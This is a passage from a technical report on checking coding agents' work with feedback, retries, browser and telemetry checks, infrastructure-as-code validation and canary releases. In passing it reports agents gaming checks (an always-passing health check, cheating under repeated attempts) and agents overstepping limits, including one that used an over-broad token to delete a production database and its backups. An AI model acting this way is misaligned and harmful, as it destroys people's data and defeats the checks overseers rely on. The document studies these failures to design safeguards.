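With this feedback, the agent can probably go straight to the statement that adds the column. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) uses nearly the same layout for feedback on web applications. In its example, an agent testing a login page reports that it filled in the email and password but found no submit button.

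The expected and observed values are often more useful than the error's location. When a function returns the wrong value, the error report points to the line of the test that compared the values, regardless of where the fault is. If the failure depends on the input, the message should include an input that triggers it. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a verifier that returns a verdict, a diagnosis and a small program that generates such an input. The diagnosis is the part most likely to be wrong, so the harness should label it as a guess.

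Raw test output makes poor feedback. The test runs in *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, could produce thousands of lines. Before each retry, its harness removes color codes, repeated errors and lines that refer to the test tool's own code, then cuts the rest to 3,000 characters. That typically leaves 5 to 15 lines for each failing test. Any such filter, whether it uses fixed rules or a model's summary, can remove a line the agent needs, so the agent should also be able to search the full log.

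The verdict should have a third value besides pass and fail, for tests that could not run properly. The *ExecCritic* harness records each test result as a pass, a failure or inconclusive, with separate fields for timeouts and infrastructure faults.

### When to retry, start afresh or call a person

If the check itself could not run, the harness should repeat it without involving the agent's code. The retry rule needs to be narrow, or it will also hide intermittent bugs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that allowed automatic retries only when a Git command failed with an input/output error or the harness lost its connection to the service that runs the agent's commands. The rule did not trigger when the tests were unreadable or the test environment was damaged, since the same attempt would have failed again.

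If the work is wrong, the agent should get a specific message and try to repair the work, preferably in the conversation where it wrote the code. The number of rounds should be small. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, each round after the fourth repaired at most 3% of misses, and more than 40% of misses remained after eight rounds. Successful repairs took a median of 17 to 19 model calls, while the agents made more than 70 calls on misses they never repaired. *ExecCritic* stops after five rounds.

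Older research on self-repair found similar limits with short programs and weaker models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), seven models gained most from the first repair and little after the second. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that the smallest models did better when they started again without seeing their failed program. Feedback that fitted the mistake could still help small models. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), robot programs recovered from 85.3% of failures within five retries when the model received an instruction matched to the failure, such as "grasp the object before lifting it", compared with 68.3% when the model simply tried again.

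For current agents, starting afresh makes sense when several repairs have failed or have begun to break other things. The harness should open a new conversation that includes what the failed attempt revealed, and restore the last version of the code that passed every check so that the agent isn't still working on the broken code. Results on BOBA-Bench give some reason to expect this to work. For 71% of chains, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeded, compared with 51% for a single attempt. But identifying the successful attempt requires a reliable check, and an agent choosing among its own attempts would face the same difficulty as the reviewers.

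A reasonable default, which no experiment has tested as a whole, looks like this:

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| A known infrastructure fault stopped the check | The harness repeats the check once or twice on the same code |
| The check ran and the work failed | The agent repairs it in the same conversation, with a specific message |
| Three repairs have failed, or a repair keeps breaking other tests | The harness restores the last verified version and starts a new attempt |
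| The new attempt also fails | A person decides whether to continue |
| A test contradicts the request, or the agent lacks access it needs | A person decides immediately |
| The change could destroy data or spend money | A person approves it even if every check passes |

The action in the fifth row should not wait for three failures, because repeated attempts encouraged cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The person who takes over needs the original request, the current changes, the failing check and a short list of what the agent has tried. If several agents share the work, the agent that wrote the code should receive the verifier's message directly, because an agent in between may shorten it or leave out details needed for the repair.

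## Checking user interfaces, services and cloud infrastructure

When the shop's upgrade test fails, the harness can pass the agent a precise database error, but a faulty web page often produces no error. Suppose the new phone-number box works, but on a small screen a cookie banner covers the Save button. The application still starts, and tests that call its functions directly still pass because they don't need to click the button. Faults between services or in a cloud account can be just as hard to see. To check this kind of work, the agent needs to use the finished system as its users would and see what happens inside it.

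### Starting a separate copy of the application

An agent needs its own running copy of the application to check a page. If two agents share a copy, one may restart it while the other is halfway through a form, and neither can tell whose change caused a fault. Each copy needs its own code folder, network port, database and logs. For the shop, the agent would start the new version on a copy of the old table, log in as a made-up customer and open the form.

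*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product built by a team at OpenAI. Codex wrote all of its roughly one million lines of code in five months, directed by three engineers at first and seven later. As Codex produced more, the engineers ran out of time to test its changes by hand. They therefore made the application start separately from each Git *worktree*, a folder that holds one version of the project, so that Codex could run one copy per change.

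Codex controls its copy of the application through Chrome's developer tools, which provide screenshots, the structure of the page and a way to click through it. It records the page before and after an action, reads the events the browser reported in between, fixes the code, restarts the application and tries again. Each copy also has temporary logs and performance measurements that Codex can search, so it can check whether the application meets a request such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms".

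For a reported bug, Codex records one video of the failure and another after the fix. The first video shows reviewers that the steps reproduce the bug. Without it, they couldn't tell whether those steps had always worked.

This is a company's account of its own work. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, but Lopopolo doesn't report how many were wrong or how the team would have done without the browser. The team also merges changes with few blocking checks and often just reruns flaky tests, reasoning that corrections take little effort. That may be reasonable for an internal product, but it would be a poor approach for a shop's payment system. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this project's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment.

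### Reading the page

The agent can gather several kinds of evidence from a browser session, and each has gaps:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Missing, overlapping or unreadable parts | Whether a button works, and anything outside the picture |
| Page structure: the browser's list of the page's elements | Text, links, form fields and their labels | A button that another element covers |
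| Browser and server logs | Crashes, failed requests and slow responses | Wrong results that cause no error |
| The saved record, read from the database | Whether the phone number was stored correctly | Whether the customer saw a confirmation |

To test whether a page saves a phone number, the agent should enter one, click Save, look for the confirmation, reload the page and then read the database. The reload is needed because a page can keep displaying a number that the server never stored. Once the agent has found the right steps, it should save them as a browser script with fixed assertions, because an agent that chooses its clicks anew on each run may work around a fault that would stop a customer.

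The harness can run simple checks whenever the agent opens a page. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) had agents turn 33 designs made in the design program Figma into working web pages. When an agent opened a preview, the harness checked for crashes, blank pages and addresses that didn't lead to a page. It then returned a diagnosis and the next step the agent had to take. In 96 runs, these checks rejected a preview 18 times, and the agents recovered 16 times.

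The harness could attach these automatic checks to Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but not to Codex, which received only the preview tool's raw output. Claude Code opened a preview in 30 of 32 runs, Gemini CLI in all 30 and Codex in only 5 of 34. Codex deployed a page in 21 of 34 runs, compared with 27 of 32 for Claude Code and 30 of 30 for Gemini CLI. Still, an expert who compared the finished pages liked Codex's about as much as Claude Code's.

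The 16 recoveries out of 18 are better evidence for the preview checks than the overall recovery rate that Gupta and Chandwani report, which is 70.3% of 590 errors. They credit structured feedback for that rate, and agents did fix all 11 build errors, which come with clear messages, but only one of six configuration errors, which don't. However, 419 of the 590 errors were failed tool calls, such as timeouts and missing files, which have little to do with the preview checks. Codex, which didn't have those checks, recovered from 74% of its errors, the highest rate of the three.

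A page can pass all these checks and still look wrong. In the same study, a vision model scored screenshots of the pages against the original designs. On individual runs, its scores barely agreed with the expert's (kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A person should still look at the page if its appearance matters.

### Adding telemetry for repairs

When clicking Save has no visible effect, the click may not have reached the program, the program may not have sent a request, the server may have rejected the request, or the page may not have handled the reply. Each fault needs a different fix. *Telemetry*, the logs, measurements and traces recorded while software runs, can show where the process stopped.

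Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TeleGen*, tested this on 101 web applications with 647 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the coding model. Their method has six steps:

1. A coding agent builds an application from a written description.
2. A browser agent attempts the tasks, such as submitting a form, and judges whether each expected result appears.
3. A coding agent adds logging to a separate copy, and the browser agent repeats the tasks there.
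4. A model condenses the logs into a short brief.
5. A repair agent reads the brief and the task results, then edits the original code, which contains none of the added logging.
6. The browser agent repeats the tasks on the repaired application.

| What the repair agent received | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 399 | 61.7% |
| Task results | 438 | 67.7% |
| Task results and raw logs | 484 | 74.8% |
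| Task results and the brief | 493 | 76.2% |

Most of the gain came from the logs themselves. Condensing them raised the number of solved tasks by only nine and saved 1.6% of the tokens. The full method cost about $0.41 per project, compared with $0.28 for repair without telemetry. It solved 106 tasks that the version without telemetry had failed, 63 of them involving navigation or forms, but failed 51 that the other had solved.

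One of the 106 is a doubtful success. In an application for recording phone calls, the browser agent had to choose a client from a drop-down list. The logs showed that the list had loaded but that nothing was selected afterwards. The repair agent replaced the drop-down with clickable cards, and the browser agent then completed the task. However, a person might have had no trouble with the original list, and the failure may have come from the browser agent's limitations. In that case, the repair changed a working page to suit the tester. A scripted browser or a person could have tried the drop-down before the repair agent replaced it.

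The browser agent also acted as the judge, and people agreed with its verdicts on 54 of 60 sampled tasks. The repair agent had seen the tasks used to grade its work, so the 76.2% result probably overstates how well these pages would handle new tasks. Luo and colleagues ran a better test on Web-Bench, a benchmark that grades with fixed browser scripts. There, telemetry raised the share of tasks solved within two attempts from 21.7% to 29.8%.

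### Checking that services work together

An application made of several services can fail even when each service starts. In one task from Ding and colleagues' deployment benchmark, an inventory service depends on a catalogue database. The service's `/ready` address must report success only while the service can reach the database. An agent could write a health check that always reports success. When the researchers tried one, it passed the benchmark's readiness stage, and only later checks rejected it.

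To test a health check, the agent should stop the database, confirm that `/ready` reports a failure, then restart the database and confirm that the service recovers. Alerts also need testing during both failure and normal operation. The benchmark's grader causes a fault to see whether the alert goes off, then watches a healthy period to see whether it stays silent. The researchers expected this two-part test to make monitoring tasks the hardest, but the models solved 73.1% of them on average, compared with 67.1% of tasks on building containers and 65.2% of tasks on arranging how services run together.

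The checks also have to last long enough. Some of the benchmark's applications start slowly, connect to the database only when the first request arrives, or gradually use more memory. Checking a single request soon after startup would miss some of these faults, so the grader requires the services to stay stable for a set period. Of the 151 failed attempts that built and started, 97 behaved wrongly and 54 responded correctly but broke a requirement, such as the ban on storing passwords as plain text.

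### Taking one cloud configuration through its checks

With *infrastructure as code*, a team describes its cloud resources in text files, and a tool creates them. Terraform is one such tool. Suppose the shop's owner wants nightly backups of the customer database in S3, Amazon's storage service. The agent writes a Terraform configuration that creates a *bucket*, which is a named storage area, and gives the shop's server permission to use it. If the agent makes several mistakes, different checks reveal them:

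| Check | Fault it reveals here | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` checks the syntax and the names of settings | The agent wrote `bucket_name` instead of `bucket` | References to things that don't exist in the account |
| `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make | The configuration looks up a server role under the wrong name | Conditions that AWS checks only when it creates something |
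| A policy tool compares the plan with the owner's rules | The bucket doesn't keep old versions of files | Anything the rules don't cover |
| `terraform apply` creates the resources in a test account | Another AWS customer already has a bucket with that name | Whether the backups work |
| A trial backup and restore | The server can read from the bucket but not write to it | Later failures, and differences between the test account and production |

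After the trial, the agent should run `terraform plan` again. The new plan should list no changes, since any remaining difference means the next deployment would alter something unexpectedly. Then the agent should delete the test resources and confirm they are gone. In this example, AWS would not delete the bucket at first because the trial backup is still in it.

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often models pass the first three checks. The July 2026 study contains 186 AWS tasks, and each failure counts at the first check that the configuration didn't pass:

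| Model and help | Passed all three | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no help | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, no help | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| The same, with up to three retries | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, with the policy text | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |

On each retry, the model received the error from the failed check. Within two attempts, 83% of tasks passed, and the third and fourth attempts added only about one percentage point. Policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because some configurations that had failed earlier checks now reached the policy check. A team that tracks only policy failures could mistake this rise for a decline in performance.

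When GPT-4o could read the policies, 11 of the 14 policy failures disappeared. Like the Pylint tests, the policies for these tasks required specific names that were not in the request, such as "example" for a bucket. Two of the remaining three policies contradicted themselves, and the third looked for a value in the wrong place. A company's real rules, such as those on encryption, should be included in the agent's instructions.

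An error message may not be enough for a small model to fix its mistake. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B often invented settings, and the error message showed that a setting was wrong without giving the right one. Invented settings accounted for 27 of its 69 failures after retries. The harness can add the resource's documentation to the error message to help the model.

Current agents probably do better, because GPT-4o is an old model and Jouini tested GPT-5.4 only without documentation or retries. Jouini also did not deploy the configurations live, so some of the 93.0% that passed validation, planning and policy checks could still fail when AWS tries to create the resources.

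### What live deployment adds

That gap used to be larger. In an earlier study, *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), Zhang, Pan and colleagues had models write templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. They deployed the templates in an AWS account that started empty and removed everything after each trial. Of the syntactically correct templates, 42.7% failed to deploy.

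The most common error was a missing value for something like a network or an access key, often apparently because the model wrote the template as if the network or key already existed. A template can also use an outdated machine image or a service that isn't available in the chosen region. Returning the error messages to the model raised Claude 3.5's success rate from 30.2% of tasks on the first attempt to 95.5% within 15 attempts.

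The 42.7% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the templates had passed only syntax and schema checks, without a planning step that might have caught some of the faults. A template that deployed successfully also wasn't necessarily what the user wanted. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the models' final templates had all the resources and settings an expert considered necessary.

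Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested much newer models on 12 live tasks, such as restoring a crashed database cluster and setting up distributed storage. Each of 18 combinations of agent and model had three attempts at every task. The graders checked whether the system worked, whether the repair survived events such as a restart, and whether the agent had cleaned up:

| Kind of check | Passed | Share |
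|---|---|---|
| Function | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Gao and colleagues found that agents often stopped as soon as they saw a sign of success. For example, an agent could correct a network setting on the running machine without saving it, and the fault would return at the next restart. The restart in the shop's upgrade test would catch this kind of mistake.

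The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, 53 of 54 attempts left a marker showing the incident as still open, so the 38.9% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. InfraBench's tasks ran on containers, virtual machines and physical servers. None used a managed cloud service, so the benchmark can't show how often a current agent's AWS configuration would fail on deployment.

Inspecting a damaged system can make it worse. In one task, agents had to recover data from a SQLite database whose latest changes were in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file could destroy the data they needed, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. The agent should copy the files first and inspect the copy.

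### When the record of the infrastructure is wrong

Terraform tracks the real resources it manages in a *state file*. If that file is wrong, a correct configuration can produce a harmful plan. freeCodeCamp gives the example of a subnet (part of a cloud network) that exists in AWS but is missing from the state file, so the next plan includes creating it again.

An old state file can do much more damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed a live system, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused confusion over which resources were safe to delete. According to Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on alexeyondata, the agent had replaced the current state file with an older one. Grigorev then let it run `terraform destroy` because he thought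 this would remove only newly created duplicates.

Validation wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the configuration's syntax didn't cause it. Someone who knew which database was live might have caught the problem by reading a list of the planned deletions. The harness can require that review by blocking any plan that deletes a database until a person approves it. It should also give test deployments their own state file and an account that can't reach production.

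### Choosing a stand-in for the real system

Mocks and recorded replies need the fewest resources of any substitute for a real service, but they can reproduce only what somebody wrote or recorded. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that declines charges above $100. If the recordings contain no declined payments, the substitute approves a charge of $100.01.

Zhang's alternative is a language model that imitates the service and answers each request as it arrives. It returned acceptable values in 93% of 110 test scenarios when it could read the service's source code, and in 18% when it couldn't. Recorded replies gave acceptable values in at most 1%, but the scenarios were deliberately weighted toward unusual cases, and the recordings lacked the contents of the replies. A more advanced method that could copy from real replies reached only 7%.

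The 18% is the more relevant figure for an outside service like the shop's texting company, whose code the owner can't read. A team that has the source code can often run the real service instead. When the source was missing, one example reply raised the share of scenarios with the right structure from 33% to 77%, though the values could still be wrong. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) generates mocks from a service's published specification and can repeat a test with different replies, including failures. That would help test what the shop does when a text fails to send, but the mock may not reproduce limits that the specification omits.

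An *emulator* is a program that reproduces many of a cloud service's functions on a local machine. Even when it behaves correctly, its speed can be misleading. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) imitated an AWS deployment locally and blocked all outside connections. The paper discarded every timing made with its first tool for limiting processor use, because the tool let a program use 1.62 cores when the limit was one.

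Temporary copies and staging environments can use the real cloud services, which makes them more faithful and more expensive:

| Stand-in | Fidelity | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | Limited to what its writer knew | Very cheap to run, but somebody has to maintain it | The mock and the program share a wrong assumption |
| Recorded replies | Accurate for recorded requests | Cheap | Unusual cases are missing, and the service may have changed |
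| Model imitating the service | Good with source code, poor without it | About $0.16 to $0.82 per service, and 1.5 to 3 seconds per request | Convincing but wrong replies |
| Emulator | Good for common functions, less reliable for permissions, limits and speed | Moderate setup, with no cloud charges | The program works locally and fails in the cloud |
| Short-lived copy in a test account | Real services, but usually little data or traffic | Cloud charges and a wait for each deployment | Forgotten resources, or access to production |
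| Staging environment | Potentially the closest to production | Constant charges and maintenance | Drift, interference between users, or access to production |

For most changes, the agent can start with mocks or an emulator and use the short-lived copy only for the final check. Staging makes sense when several teams' services have to work together for longer periods.

An agent working in a staging environment can still damage production unless the two are actually separated. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor was doing a routine task in staging when it deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

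According to Techzine, the agent had run into a credentials problem and used a token, a kind of access key, that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad permissions on Railway. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back. Railway already let users undo a deletion made on its website within 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

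Staging therefore needs the same kind of boundary test as a sandbox. Before letting an agent into staging, the team should use every credential the agent can reach to try a harmless request to production, such as listing its databases.

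## Using feedback from deployment and production

A staging environment contains what somebody thought to copy. Suppose the shop's text-message feature has passed its tests in staging, where ten made-up customers place one order at a time. Several kinds of fault could still appear after release:

| What differs in production | A fault that staging could miss |
|---|---|
| Data | Two old customers share an email address, and the new code assumes that nobody does |
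| Load | 200 orders become ready at once, and the texting company rejects most of the messages |
| Permissions | The live account isn't allowed to send texts abroad |
| Versions | A second server runs an older release of a library |
| Users | A customer clicks Save twice and gets two texts |

Heavy load can cause failures that a test sending one request at a time would probably miss. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created such a failure in a hotel-booking application whose services waited only 50 milliseconds for each other's replies and retried up to 30 times. With 3,000 requests arriving every second, a brief shortage of processing power made the requests time out together. The retries then kept the system overloaded after the shortage had ended.

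Live systems also change while their documentation stays the same. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which agents followed more than 54,000 documented procedures in Alibaba Cloud's web console. Product teams confirmed 4,399 defects, about one for every 12 procedures. An agent that plans its work from the documentation would run into the same defects.

Other people and agents may also be changing production at the same time. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two agents working on one virtual machine. One wants to delete it permanently, and the other wants to delete and recreate it. If both retry after errors, whether the machine exists at the end depends on timing. Neither agent can work out what went wrong, because the provider's error messages include nothing about the other agent.

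### Early and late checks at Bloomberg

Faults found in production are expensive, so it helps to catch as many as possible earlier. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that together produced 2,333 pull requests and differed in how early they caught faults. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to the widely used CMake. The other changed Python programs so that each declares and bundles its own packages instead of using a shared set.

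The paper compares the campaigns by the depth of their validation loops, meaning how far an error can get before a check can catch it.

The C++ pipeline checks its work before it opens a pull request. The model reads the old build file and extracts its sources, libraries and settings into a structured record. Ordinary code checks the record's format, and templates turn it into CMake files. The pipeline then builds the project and runs its unit tests.

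In the Python pipeline, the most important check comes when the team that owns the program deploys and runs it, because a wrong dependency can pass every earlier check and fail only then. The model writes the migration, and seven fixed rules check for known oversights. The pipeline also runs command-line programs with `--help` before and after the change, and compares the packaged files with those already deployed.

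Corchero and colleagues counted the outcomes on June 30, 2026, at least two months after the pipelines had opened each pull request:

| Outcome | C++ (early checks) | Python (late checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Total | 2,039 | 294 |

Neither migration had a deadline, which helps explain why most pull requests received no decision. When developers did decide, they merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones.

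Corchero and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the early checks, which seems plausible. A reviewer of a C++ change knew that it had compiled and passed tests, while the owner of a Python program had to deploy the change to find out. But the C++ projects were also more alike, so one fix helped many of them. The C++ campaign started earlier, had a part-time engineer to support reviews, and may have seemed less risky to the owners. Two campaigns aren't enough to separate these causes.

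Some of the Python checks also ran later than necessary. One developer reported that a pull request was useful but broke some unit tests, and wished the bot had run them first. The team now plans to do that. It helps to check whether the project already has a test for a fault before accepting that the fault can only appear in production.

Merge rates are a rough form of feedback. Owners rejected the Python change in 51 repositories, but in 34 of these they later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the generated work. An agent that learned only from merges would treat all 34 as failures.

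### Choosing dependencies from production records

The Python pipeline also used telemetry from production as an input. Bloomberg records which scripts run, which version of Python runs them and which modules they load. The pipeline compares these records with the imports it finds in the source code:

| In the source code | Loaded in production | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Treats the dependency as confirmed and uses the deployed version |
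| Yes | No | Gives it to the model without a fixed version, because it may be optional, only for tests, or unused |
| No | Yes | Usually leaves it out, because another package normally brings it in |

A module can have a different name from the package that provides it, as with `docx` and `python-docx`. Bloomberg therefore also built a single company-wide mapping from the modules it saw in production to their packages.

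The records supplied information that source code alone couldn't have. According to the team, the records revealed plugins that programs load only while running, and scripts that nobody ran any more. They also prevented failures in which a range of package versions worked on one group of servers but broke on another.

Corchero and colleagues consider the telemetry essential, but they never ran an ablation, which would have repeated the pipeline on the same repositories without telemetry. It would have shown how many migrations succeeded because of the telemetry. The campaign that used telemetry had the lower merge rate, possibly for other reasons, so comparing merge rates can't replace an ablation. Production records, like a trace of a single run, also miss dependencies that no program has needed yet.

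### A safe release loop

For an ordinary change, an agent can use production evidence without having free access to production. The phone-number change could go through these steps:

1. The agent reads production logs, error counts and table structures with a credential that can't change anything. The harness removes customers' details first. In this case, the agent would see that the `phone` column is missing before it wrote any code.
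2. It tries the change in staging, including the upgrade test.
3. The release system gives the new version to a small share of customers, which is a *canary release*. Each customer stays on one version, so nobody switches halfway through an order.
4. The system compares the two versions over the same hours. Comparing the new version with last week's results could mistake a holiday rush for a fault.
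5. If errors exceed a limit that the owner set in advance, the system returns everyone to the old version. This is a *rollback*, and it shouldn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own change. Otherwise, the system gradually gives the new version to more customers.
6. The agent turns any failure into a regression test, which has to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.

The comparison should use evidence that the agent didn't write. Rong and colleagues use the cloud provider's audit log, which records the requests its services received, to confirm that an agent's action took effect. For the shop, the texting company's delivery records would be better evidence than a line reading "text sent" in the application's own log.

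A rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't undo changes to the data or recall text messages already sent. During a canary release, both versions usually share one database. Adding an empty `phone` column is normally safe because the old version can ignore it, but renaming an existing column would immediately break the old version, which customers outside the canary are still using. It is safer to add the new column first, move everyone to the new version, and delete the old column in a later release, when nobody expects to roll back.

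To learn from a failure, the team also needs to know which agent session produced the change. Hou, Li and colleagues found in *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) that common tools for monitoring agents don't connect a session to what later happens to its code by default. In their own small deployment, the service meant to log model requests recorded only 91 of 6,775, because the rest used subscription accounts that bypassed it. A simple remedy is to store the session's identifier with each commit and release.

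### How many requests a canary needs

A canary release can miss a fault simply because too few people have used it. Let *p₁* be the old version's error rate and *p₂* the higher rate that the team wants to detect. If both versions receive the same number of requests, each needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests per version. The number depends heavily on how small a rise the team wants to catch:

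| Old error rate | New error rate | Requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Most canaries get much less than half of the traffic. If the new version gets 5%, the old version's rate is known more precisely, so the canary needs only about 1,600 requests. But the whole system must handle about 32,000 requests before the canary receives that many, which would take a little over three days at a site with 10,000 requests a day. With an equal split, the test would take about half a day but expose half the customers to any fault.

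A short run without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. A version that fails on 1% of requests has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of handling 300 requests without a failure, so 300 clean requests are still compatible with an error rate close to 1%. In general, after *n* requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

Large faults show up much sooner. Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and the system rolls back if the canary fails on eight or more of its first 300 requests. A version with the normal error rate would be rolled back about 1% of the time. The rule would catch a version with a 5% error rate about 98% of the time, but it would catch one with a 2% rate only about a quarter of the time. A team can use a quick rule like this to catch serious faults and still wait for the full sample before giving the version to everyone.

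These figures assume that requests fail independently. If one customer sends half of the canary's requests, a sample of 2,300 gives much less information than 2,300 independent requests would. Repeated checking also causes false alarms. A team that runs the 5% test ten times as the data arrives, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists. It should use a test designed for repeated checks, or decide beforehand when to check.

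The shop has too little traffic for most of this. With 100 requests a day, split equally between the old and new versions, it would need about 46 days to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. A new kind of error can be caught without statistics. If the old version has never reported a missing column and the new one does so once, the system should stop the release. It also helps to count failures for the changed feature separately, since a few failed phone numbers are easy to miss among thousands of successful page views.

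### Useful logs in agent-written code

A canary comparison counts only recorded failures. Coding agents write many log messages but often leave out the information needed to identify a fault. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 200 descriptions of multi-service systems. The researchers ran the generated systems, sent them requests and caused up to 13 kinds of fault, such as stopping a database or slowing the network. Then they searched the logs for messages that specifically indicated each fault.

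| Model | Systems that ran | Faults visible in logs, out of all 1,615 | Faults visible in systems that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% |

The last column is the fairer measure of logging, because a system that never ran couldn't have logged anything. Even by that measure, most faults left no specific message. Across the three models, logs indicated 27% of the cases where another service returned an error, 8% of stopped databases and 1% of wrong clocks.

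Operators might still have noticed some of the other faults. The study searched only logs, and a shortage of processing power would normally show up in the server's measurements. The search also relied on expected wording, so it may have missed some useful messages. But an engineer trying to explain a failed order would have found little help in most of these logs.

In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues removed the logging from 1,223 pieces of human-written code and had agents restore it. The agents were better at putting messages in the right places than at choosing what to record. When explicitly asked for better logging, GPT-5.5 wrote 4.9 log statements per piece instead of 2.1, but their content matched the original less closely, with the score falling from 0.36 to 0.26 out of 1. Showing it examples from the same file raised the score to 0.38.

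The researchers also wrote guidance based on about 200 real improvements to logging. It raised the share of faults that were visible from 4.95% to 13.62% for GPT-5.5, but by only one percentage point for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5 for Gemini. Written advice isn't enough, so the harness should cause an important failure in staging and check that the failure can be identified from the log. For the shop, a useful entry would be `version=2.4 action=save_phone error="no such column: phone"`. It gives the release, action and cause without storing the customer's number.

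### What a steady revert rate misses

Many teams judge changes after release by how often developers *revert* them (undo them with another change). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The developers nearly did so within ten months, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise.

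Meanwhile, people were checking less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert rate is not enough evidence that the drop in human review didn't matter.

One problem is that the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises, if pull requests grow faster. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. A team that went from 1,000 pull requests with 20 reverts to 1,800 with 28 would see its revert rate fall from 2% to 1.6%.

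A revert also happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. The shop's owner would probably just add the missing column, which would count as a bug fix. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without records of the bugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. But they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

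He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that interpretation seems right. Counting reverts misses service failures that engineers repaired in other ways, faults that nobody has noticed, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. A team that wants to catch these problems should also count incidents, rollbacks and later fixes, and link each to the change that caused it.

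### Agents that repair live systems

Some agents start from the other end, with an alert from a system that has already failed. SREGym tests this with 90 failures in running applications. Each agent has to diagnose the cause and then repair the system, and the benchmark checks the system itself instead of trusting the alert. Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times, both in a quiet system and with unrelated disturbances such as restarting services:

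| Agent and model | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet system | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The agents tended to blame the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes one of the disturbances. When the fault made a disk return occasional errors, neither Stratus nor Claude Code suggested examining the disk in any run. Both blamed the application's error handling instead.

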